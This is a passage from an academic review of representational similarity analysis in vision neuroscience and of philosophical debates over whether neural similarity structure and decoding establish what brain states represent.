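The most familiar confound in object recognition is between category and shape. If the images show two round animals and two long tools, a model that represents only shape and a model that represents only category predict the same distances, so their RDMs have a correlation of 1. Replacing one animal with a snake and one tool with a round tape measure lowers the correlation to −0.5, if each model predicts a distance of 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". The correlation is negative because no two of the four images share both shape and category.

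In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) recommend designs of this kind. Their main example is an experiment by Bracci and Op de Beeck with 54 images, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes. With such a set, the correlation between the idealised shape and category models would be only −0.14. In several higher visual areas, the distances between voxel patterns correlated with both shape and category. Bracci and colleagues call the correlation with category a residual category effect because shape could not account for it.

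Another experiment compared bare hands with gloves, and clothed torsos with shirts. The two items in each pair have nearly the same outline, but only one is a body part. A decoder trained on one pair could tell body parts from clothes in the other pair, using signals from 130 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

Jozwik and colleagues found that visual features and category labels explained the distances in human IT about equally well. Bracci and colleagues point out that the features included "head" and "torso", which are nearly categories themselves. The equal fit therefore does little to show whether IT represents categories or only the visual features that usually go with them.

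With independent designs, researchers can separate category only from the features they have thought of, and they can't separate it from all features, because people recognise categories partly by their features. The more features a design controls, the less its images resemble what people normally see. Bracci and colleagues stress that a residual category effect shows only that category information is present, not that the brain uses it.

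Experiments with people blind from birth remove visual features. In one, blind participants heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and other objects. A decoder trained on their brain patterns could identify which of these categories sighted people were looking at. Visual experience cannot have produced this match, but it is still unclear what the two groups' representations have in common.

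### The dispute over networks as models of vision

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism beyond RSA. They reject the common claim that deep networks are the best current models of human object recognition. The claim rests on how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors and brain responses. In most of these tests, the images vary in many ways at once, and the researcher calculates one score over all the images. A controlled experiment would instead change one property, such as texture, and measure the effect.

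Bowers and colleagues' chief example is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour. Some of its data come from experiments that varied one property at a time. One compared photographs with line drawings to test how much networks rely on shape. But Brain-Score averages over the conditions, so a network that scored 0.8 on photographs and 0.2 on drawings would have the same average as one that scored 0.5 on both, though only the first depends heavily on what drawings leave out. They add that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychological experiments on vision.

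The journal published the critique with 29 commentaries. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), some of whom built Brain-Score, object that the critics offer no alternative model, avoid public benchmarks and favour a separate model for each phenomenon. They plan to add more comparisons with humans to Brain-Score. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) think researchers can use a general framework such as deep networks to describe human cognition as a whole without neglecting individual findings. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers use networks to express many hypotheses.

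Linsley and Serre (2023) partly agree with the critics in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. They report that the strategies of networks and people diverge more as networks grow, and they call for different training data and learning algorithms.

Bowers and his co-authors replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they had never asked anyone to abandon deep networks. Both sides expect these networks to play an important part in vision research, but they disagree about what models are for. Bowers and his co-authors want models that explain the results of experiments, and they think improving predictions on benchmarks is a poor way to develop such models.

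The lack of an alternative matters when choosing the best model, but it does not affect whether a high score shows that a network and a brain use the same features. Adding comparisons to a benchmark helps only if researchers report the conditions separately. Golan and colleagues' point applies to successes as well as failures. If each network expresses a different hypothesis, one network's failure does not refute the others, and one network's high score does not support deep networks in general.

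### Equivalent codes with different distances

A low score can mislead too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four neurons that respond to a direction *x*, which can lie anywhere on a circle. The response of neuron *i* is

*r*ᵢ = max(0, cos(*x* − *θ*ᵢ))

where *θ*ᵢ is its preferred direction. The neuron responds to directions less than 90 degrees from *θ*ᵢ and is silent otherwise. The four preferred directions are *φ*, *φ* + 90°, *φ* + 180° and *φ* + 270°, so changing *φ* turns the whole set without altering the spacing.

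Suppose an experimenter tests the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If *φ* is 0, each direction activates one neuron, with a response of 1. If *φ* is 45 degrees, each activates two neurons, with responses of 0.71, and neighbouring directions share one active neuron. For *φ* between 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product of the patterns for two neighbouring directions is sin *φ* cos *φ*. Every pattern has a length of 1, so the squared distance between neighbours is 2 − 2 sin *φ* cos *φ*.

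| *φ* | Inner product of neighbours | Squared distance, neighbours | Squared distance, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With *φ* at 0, the RDM is that of a code with one neuron per stimulus. At 45 degrees, it is that of a population code in which neighbouring stimuli resemble each other. Yet a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Neurons 1 and 3 prefer opposite directions and are never active together, so neuron 1 minus neuron 3, which we can call *a*, always equals cos(*x* − *φ*). Neuron 2 minus neuron 4, or *b*, equals sin(*x* − *φ*). Then

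cos *x* = *a* cos *φ* − *b* sin *φ*

sin *x* = *a* sin *φ* + *b* cos *φ*

For any fixed *φ* these are weighted sums of the four responses, and together they determine *x*. A different *φ* only requires different weights.

In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, rotating the response space changed the tuning but not the distances. Here, turning the preferred directions does not rotate the response space, because each neuron sets negative values to 0 after the turn.

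The equivalence holds for tasks that treat all directions alike. All directions must be equally common, and an error of a given size must matter equally at each one. Turning the stimulus must also either turn the correct answer by the same amount or leave it unchanged. Under these conditions, average performance is the same for every *φ*, provided the readout turns with the neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this also holds for standard kinds of neural noise, including Poisson noise.

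Which population encodes direction better can depend on which directions an animal needs to tell apart. Suppose each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1 and the animal only needs to tell 0 degrees from 90. The best readout is right 76% of the time for the population with *φ* = 0 and 69% of the time for the one with *φ* = 45 degrees. For telling 45 degrees from 135, the percentages are reversed. The RDM describes the four tested directions correctly, but it doesn't show that one population encodes direction better in general.

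The effect shrinks as more neurons cover the circle. With eight equally broad neurons, the range of the normalised inner product falls from 0.5 to 0.10, and with 16 it is about 0.02. Narrower tuning widens the range again. Training can also leave a network with few distinct tunings. In some simulations with 15 units, the units clustered around four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

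To test whether the effect occurs with images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce a handwritten Japanese character at 180 different angles. How well a network did this was almost uncorrelated with its *φ* (0.03). But the larger the difference in *φ* between two networks, the lower their similarity by CKA (a correlation of −0.91).

RSA compares two systems' responses to the same stimuli and assumes that each stimulus has the same place in both codes. A researcher who knows the symmetry can test this assumption by sampling the angles finely, shifting one system's stimulus labels, and recalculating the score after each step. If some shift restores the match, the two codes differ only in their offset.

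Photographs of objects seldom have this symmetry, since upside-down cars are much rarer than upright ones. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the similarities in three standard image networks also changed when they rotated the images, but they do not claim that the rotated versions are equivalent for recognising objects. The problem is therefore more serious for studies of orientation or direction than for comparisons like the one with the 92 images.

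### When one feature dominates the variance

A network can also compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a single input, which is easy. The other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The networks learned to do both perfectly on new lists. But in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the units' responses and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

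A tenfold difference in variance makes the easy feature dominate the RDM, because each feature contributes to the squared distances in proportion to its variance. If the two features are independent over a large set of stimuli and nothing else affects the responses, the network's RDM has a correlation of 0.995 with that of a system that represents only the easy feature, and 0.10 with that of a system that represents only the hard feature.

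Simulations with RSA showed the same bias toward easy features. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone, and very different from those trained on the hard one alone. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Similarity scores can therefore be high for systems with different abilities and low for systems with the same abilities.

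The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods require different intermediate units, so two networks can give identical answers but have different distances between their representations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance that came from its four inputs.

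Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. But the bias does not always favour the simplest feature. Some image networks that had to report an object's colour, texture and shape represented colour most strongly, as expected. Others, with connections that let signals skip layers, represented shape most strongly even though they had also learned colour first. Researchers therefore can't correct an RDM by assuming that it exaggerates the simplest feature.

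Using RSA to judge which features matter assumes that a feature's share of the variance reflects its importance to the system. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption by shifting a network's responses along the direction of the hard feature. The shift reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test list and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a larger shift, so the network depended on the hard feature despite its small share of the variance.

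Nobody knows whether brains have the same bias. If they do, the noise ceiling becomes harder to interpret. Two people might compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, so their RDMs would differ. This would lower the ceiling, and a model could reach it without computing the feature. In the simulations, a network trained only on easy features matched the networks trained on hard ones better than those networks matched each other, even though it could not do their tasks.

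Changing the measure does not solve the problem. The results were similar with cosine distances, and Lampinen and colleagues expect soft matching to have the same weakness because it relies on correlations between units. Giving every dimension equal weight would mostly amplify noise, since only two dimensions in the simple network's last layer affect its answers. Researchers can show that a feature matters by intervening on it, but they usually intervene on features that an analysis of variance has already revealed.

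A better check starts with a list of what the system can do. The researcher then fits a decoder for each ability and tests whether the dimensions that dominate the RDM are enough to support it. In the simple network, answers about the easy feature stayed perfect when only the two dimensions with the most variance were kept, but answers about the hard feature fell to chance.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a related strategy, comparing systems only along the dimensions relevant to a task. It finds that networks match the brain less well when they classify photographs more accurately. RSA on the category averages gave the same result, so the conclusion here did not depend on the choice between the two measures. A task-based comparison will still miss features that support only untested abilities.

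## From similarity structure to representational content

Suppose researchers have measured every distance between the response patterns in a monkey's IT and know which image features produce each pattern. They could still disagree about whether a particular pattern represents a face or merely tends to occur when a face is in view.

### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, such as ink on a page or the firing of neurons. The content is what the representation is about. In the invented table, the pattern for face 2 is (4, 2, 0), and none of these numbers describes the face. Distances between patterns are properties of vehicles, so inferring content from an RDM requires a further argument.

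The working definition has two conditions: a representation carries information, and later stages use that information. Philosophers usually add a third, that a representation can be wrong. If a neuron represents whatever makes it fire, no neuron's response could be wrong. For example, a neuron that fires to faces and occasionally to a round clock would have the content "a face or a round clock", so its response to the clock would be correct.

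The information carried by the firing doesn't settle whether the response to a clock is an error, because the firing correlates better with faces and clocks together than with faces alone. How the rest of the brain uses the firing might settle it. If later stages respond by directing the monkey's gaze to where the eyes should be, this helps the monkey when it sees a face but not when it sees a clock, which is a reason to call the response to the clock an error. The same question arises for real neurons, such as the face cells that Sharma and colleagues recorded. Those cells' responses to face-like objects could be mistakes about faces or accurate responses to certain shapes, depending on what the rest of the brain does with them.

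### Content as a place among other states

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in the 1980s that the meaning of a network's state depends on its position among the network's other possible states. On this view, a pattern means "dog" because it lies near the patterns for wolves and cats and far from those for lamps. This turns second-order isomorphism into a theory of content. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some findings in its favour, such as that people largely agree about which things are similar and that they identify a word faster after seeing a related one.

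Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's theory, which they named "state-space semantics", in 1992. They argued that two people's concepts can occupy similar positions only if they lie in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. But different brains have different neurons, so their axes don't correspond. Churchland would already need a theory of sameness of meaning to say that an axis in one brain means the same as an axis in another.

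Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes don't have to correspond. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distance relations to the other points in its own space. They measured this by correlating the distances in one space with those in the other, ten years before RSA had its name. To test the idea, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in different formats, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sense organs of different species.

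In one experiment, the networks had between 3 and 10 units in their middle layer. Among networks that used the same input format, the distances in this layer had an average correlation of 0.93, although they correlated only weakly with the distances between the inputs. This answers the objection about dimensions, because the distances can be compared even between a space with three axes and one with ten. Comparisons between formats gave mixed results. In an earlier experiment, networks with three of the formats had correlations above 0.8 with one another, but the distances between inputs were already almost the same in two of those formats. In the later experiment, networks that received light measurements and networks that received numbers from a list sorted by colour had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this lower correlation to shorter training. Even so, networks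 that sort the same colours into the same categories can evidently have quite different geometries.

Churchland adopted their reply in 1998. Raizada later asked whether the reply holds for brains, and proposed testing this by using one person's similarity space to decode another's brain activity. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues matched photographs across eight people's scans, which suggests that it does hold, at least roughly.

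Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that even a good measure of similar content could not replace sameness of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. They also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it matters which one. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one, but an animal's survival depends on the difference.

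The first of these points applies mainly to thoughts that can be true or false. A visual area may not need such content, since a rough estimate of an object's shape can be useful without being exactly right. The tiger is a harder case for RSA, because a small distance in an RDM may correspond to the difference that matters most to the animal, as with the hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

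### One structure, many domains

Laakso and Cottrell assumed they could label each point with the stimulus that produced it. A theory that derives content from distances alone can't rely on these labels, because it has to explain them. The problem arises, for example, with two neurons whose responses to four directions of movement form a square.

| Response pattern | Original label | Label after a quarter turn |
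|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Right | Up |
| (1, 2) | Up | Left |
| (0, 1) | Left | Down |
| (1, 0) | Down | Right |

The squared distance is 2 between patterns for neighbouring directions and 4 between patterns for opposite ones. Both sets of labels are among the 8, out of 24 possible, that fit these distances perfectly. The distances show which patterns represent opposite directions, but not which pair represents up and down. If content consisted only of distance relations, all four patterns would have the same content, because each has two neighbours at a squared distance of 2 and one opposite at 4.

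Less symmetrical spaces avoid this problem. In the invented table of faces, house and car, only one way of matching the four images to the patterns fits all six distances. But this works only if we already know that the patterns represent those images. Four lamps could be hung in a room with the same distances between them, even though the patterns don't represent lamps.

Churchland could reply that a brain's space contains so many objects that nothing else is likely to share its structure. Coincidences become rarer as a structure grows, but Dujmović and colleagues' mimic effects show that quite different features can produce very similar distances between the images in the sets researchers use. Even a unique match would not explain why matching something should amount to being about it.

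### Reading content from relations alone

How much the relations inside a system reveal about what it represents is partly an empirical question. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) measures ambiguity as *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* once the representation *R* is known. A unit that is equally likely to stand for any of ten digits has an ambiguity of about 3.3 bits, while one that can stand for only a single digit has an ambiguity of 0.

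Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit per digit, then shuffled the output units and tried to work out which digit each one represented using only the similarities between their incoming weights. A program compared these similarities with an average from five networks whose labels were known, and searched all 3,628,800 possible orders for the best match. With standard training, it identified 38% of the units, compared with 10% expected by chance. It identified all of them when the networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step.

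In the same experiment, the program was right half the time with only two output units, which is chance, because similarity is symmetric and so can't be used to tell two units apart. Accuracy relative to chance rose with every added unit. In a separate test, a trained decoder was substantially less accurate when it received only one unit's similarities to the others and not the similarities among those others. A unit's place in the structure therefore depends on the whole structure, as Churchland's theory implies.

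But the networks recognised digits almost equally well with and without dropout. The output unit for "7" responded to 7s in both, although in the standard networks its relations to the other nine units were often not enough to identify it. This counts against the view that these relations give the unit its content. A structuralist could answer that these relations are only a small part of the network's structure, and that the rest might determine the unit's content.

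The program also relied on labelled networks. Lässig considers the objection that this makes it an external decoder, like software that turns a string of bits into a picture, and replies that the program finds structure in the network instead of imposing a convention. It does find structure, but it would assign digits just as confidently to ten other categories whose similarities to one another matched those of the ten digits.

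The same question is harder to answer in a brain. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (Lässig, November 2026) used recordings from 12,894 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse that had watched a film. A decoder had to estimate each neuron's preferred edge orientation from only the correlations among 512 neurons at a time, with no information about the film. It learned from labelled neurons in one half of the data and was tested on the other half.

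The decoder's average error was 25 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for uninformed guessing and 41 degrees for always guessing the best single orientation. It correctly classified a neuron's preference as closer to horizontal or to vertical 79% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. For neurons that preferred diagonal edges, it did little better than chance.

The square example applies to orientation because orientation is circular. Lässig sorted the neurons into eight groups by preferred orientation and found that the correlations between groups were nearly the same around the circle. When the analysis kept only this symmetrical part, matching one half of the neurons to the other recovered the order of the groups perfectly, but not which group was which. Small departures from symmetry supplied the missing information. In V1, neurons that preferred the most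 common orientation responded more alike than neurons in other groups did. In simulated populations, this irregularity alone was enough to recover the absolute orientations in all 15 runs. However, Lässig could not remove it from the real data to confirm that the decoder relied on it.

Relations can thus contain a surprising amount of information about a neuron's tuning, but labelled neurons were needed to link the irregularity to a particular orientation. This link differs between areas of the mouse's visual cortex. In a neighbouring area, the neurons that responded most alike preferred an orientation 22.5 degrees away from the one in V1, so applying V1's rule there would give the wrong orientations. In recordings from 33 mice, a decoder trained on some mice worked on others only when each sample mixed neurons from several animals, and even then its errors were around 37 degrees.

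### Why decoding does not establish representation

If internal relations need an anchor in the outside world, the information that neural activity carries about stimuli is an obvious candidate. Experimenters measure this information by decoding it, and often conclude that a brain area represents whatever they can decode from it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

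They reconstruct the case for the dictum as follows. Successful decoding shows that the information is present. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use. A linear decoder resembles a neuron that adds up its inputs, so later stages could extract whatever the decoder can. Kriegeskorte and Kievit build the last step into a definition, calling a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activity can read it out.

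Ritchie and colleagues argue that a linear decoder cannot stand in for later stages of the brain, because it will exploit any difference between the responses to two conditions, whether or not those stages use that difference. For example, experimenters can decode the direction of a moving pattern from functional MRI signals with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in the middle temporal area. Yet most neurons in the middle temporal area are tuned to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Decoding is probably more accurate in V1 because of a bias in how its responses are laid out across voxels, which has little to do with how either area codes motion.

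Failure to decode information from a brain region doesn't show that the region lacks it. Single neurons in the front face patches of monkeys strongly distinguish individual faces, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity there from functional MRI. A decoder may also succeed by relying on a code that the system doesn't use. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* used decimal features to decode numbers stored in binary. This works because fixed rules relate the two number systems. For instance, the last binary digit is 1 whenever the last decimal digit is odd.

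One defence of the dictum restricts it to information that predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, but the information was stronger on correct responses only in the later area. Ritchie and colleagues accept such a link to behaviour as evidence of representation, but not as sufficient evidence. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees an illusion because it influences later processing, without V1 representing what the person sees.

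One recommendation is to link the structure of the response space to a psychological model of how people decide. In two studies that did this, people categorised objects faster when the response pattern lay farther from the decoder's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. RSA suits this strategy because it can compare neural distances with people's judgements of similarity. Even so, only an intervention could rule out the possibility that an area merely receives a copy of the relevant signal.

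### Proxy vehicles and content through use

The philosopher Adina Roskies defended a more favourable view of RSA in 2021. She accepts that voxel values can't be vehicles, because a vehicle has to affect later processing and an experimenter's measurement of blood oxygen doesn't. The real vehicles are unidentified groups of neurons within the voxels. But reliable patterns across voxels indicate where to look for them, so Roskies calls the patterns "proxy vehicles" and what they reveal "provisional representations".

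RSA can still be informative about content, in her view, because it shows which known structure an area's responses resemble. It can even help identify errors in representation. Suppose an area arranges animals by how dangerous they are, and a picture of a mouse produces a pattern among those for lions and bears. If the person also backs away from the mouse, it makes sense to say that the brain has misrepresented it as dangerous.

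Roskies concedes that RSA doesn't show whether later stages read the information, but she points out that psychologists accept mental representations on less direct evidence. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people took longer to compare two objects the more one was turned relative to the other, and inferred that people rotate mental images of objects. Their experiment gave no access to a vehicle. The comparison is fair with respect to vehicles, but Shepard and Metzler measured behaviour, so what they inferred at least had to explain what people did. Many RSA studies don't measure behaviour. Roskies's better example is a 2014 experiment by Ian Charest and colleagues, in which differences between people's IT geometries for familiar objects predicted differences in how those people judged the objects' similarity.

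Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that an internal state's content depends partly on how the system uses it. The state has content when its relation to something in the world helps explain how the system performs its functions, which are the outcomes that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. The relation may be a correlation or a match in structure. For example, each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the animal is at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. If the rat uses these links to plan routes, their match with the layout of its surroundings explains why it reaches food, and so contributes to their content.

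On this account, the labels for the four directions in the square are no longer interchangeable. The pattern (2, 1) means "right" if it occurs with movement to the right and makes the animal turn the correct way. The account also excludes the lamps, because their arrangement explains nothing that the animal does. However, the way an animal uses a signal doesn't always determine one precise content. A monkey's behaviour might succeed equally well whether a signal meant "face" or "front of a head".

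Shea's condition is hard for RSA to meet. The patterns for two objects usually occur at different times, so no later neuron receives the distance between them as a signal. A readout can still depend on distance if it treats nearby patterns alike. For example, an animal that has learned to avoid one snake may avoid another that produces a similar pattern. Researchers would have to show that the behaviour follows the neural distances and changes when they alter the patterns. Facchin goes further in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, arguing that no structures in the brain, whether single neurons or neural maps, meet the requirements for map-like representations.

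### Brette's doubts about coding

The neuroscientist Romain Brette questions whether neurons code for things at all. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that a neuron "codes" for a property only while the experimenter holds everything else constant. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes to a vertical edge and 5 to a tilted one, and both counts halve when the contrast halves. Five spikes could then mean a vertical edge at half contrast or a tilted one at full contrast.

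A population code solves this case. If a second neuron has the opposite preference, the faint vertical edge evokes 5 and 2.5 spikes and the sharp tilted edge evokes 5 and 10, so the two responses together distinguish the edges. But natural scenes vary in many more ways than contrast, and isolated objects on grey backgrounds can't show whether a code works across all that variation.

Brette's second argument is that an experimenter can match spikes to stimuli because they observe both, but the brain has only the spikes. Brette thinks that perception has to build its knowledge from the relations between sensory signals and actions, and that neural codes are unsuitable for this because they contain no relations. That is a fair criticism of a list of labelled neurons, but response patterns in a shared space do have relations to one another. Evolution and learning can also adjust a later neuron's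 connections until its output produces suitable behaviour, without any need for the neuron to decode what a spike means. This is close to what Shea's theory requires.

He also objects that spike counts averaged over many presentations of a stimulus are a product of the experiment. In the brain, each spike has its effect at a particular moment, in a system whose output changes its own input. Defenders of coding can answer that a count is a reasonable summary if later neurons add up spikes over a similar period. Whether they do so has to be tested, and the switch in code partway through face-patch responses shows that a count over too long a period can mix two codes.

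### A concept cell and an IT pattern

The Jennifer Aniston neuron carried information about both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. That information alone doesn't determine whether the neuron represents one actress or both, and nobody has shown what later stages of processing do when it fires.

The unit that responded both to the Sydney Opera House and to the temple that the patient mistook for it comes closer to an example of misrepresentation. If the unit represents the Opera House, it misrepresented the temple, and the patient's mistake supports this interpretation. But the unit might have reflected a mistake made elsewhere in the brain. Anyone who claims that a concept cell represents a person or a building by itself has to show that its firing influences what the patient recalls or reports, and that neurons with different tuning aren't producing the same effect.

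A response pattern in IT also carries information about objects, but the stimulation experiments are evidence only that the brain uses the activity of clusters of neurons to recognise a broad category. The vehicle is less clear than for a single cell, because the full patterns that Hung and colleagues decoded never occurred in any brain. To show that such a pattern represents a particular face, supporters of population codes have to identify neurons that are active together and whose joint activity is used by later stages of processing. They could then shift the pattern towards the pattern for another face, without changing the picture, and see whether the monkey mistakes the first face for the second.
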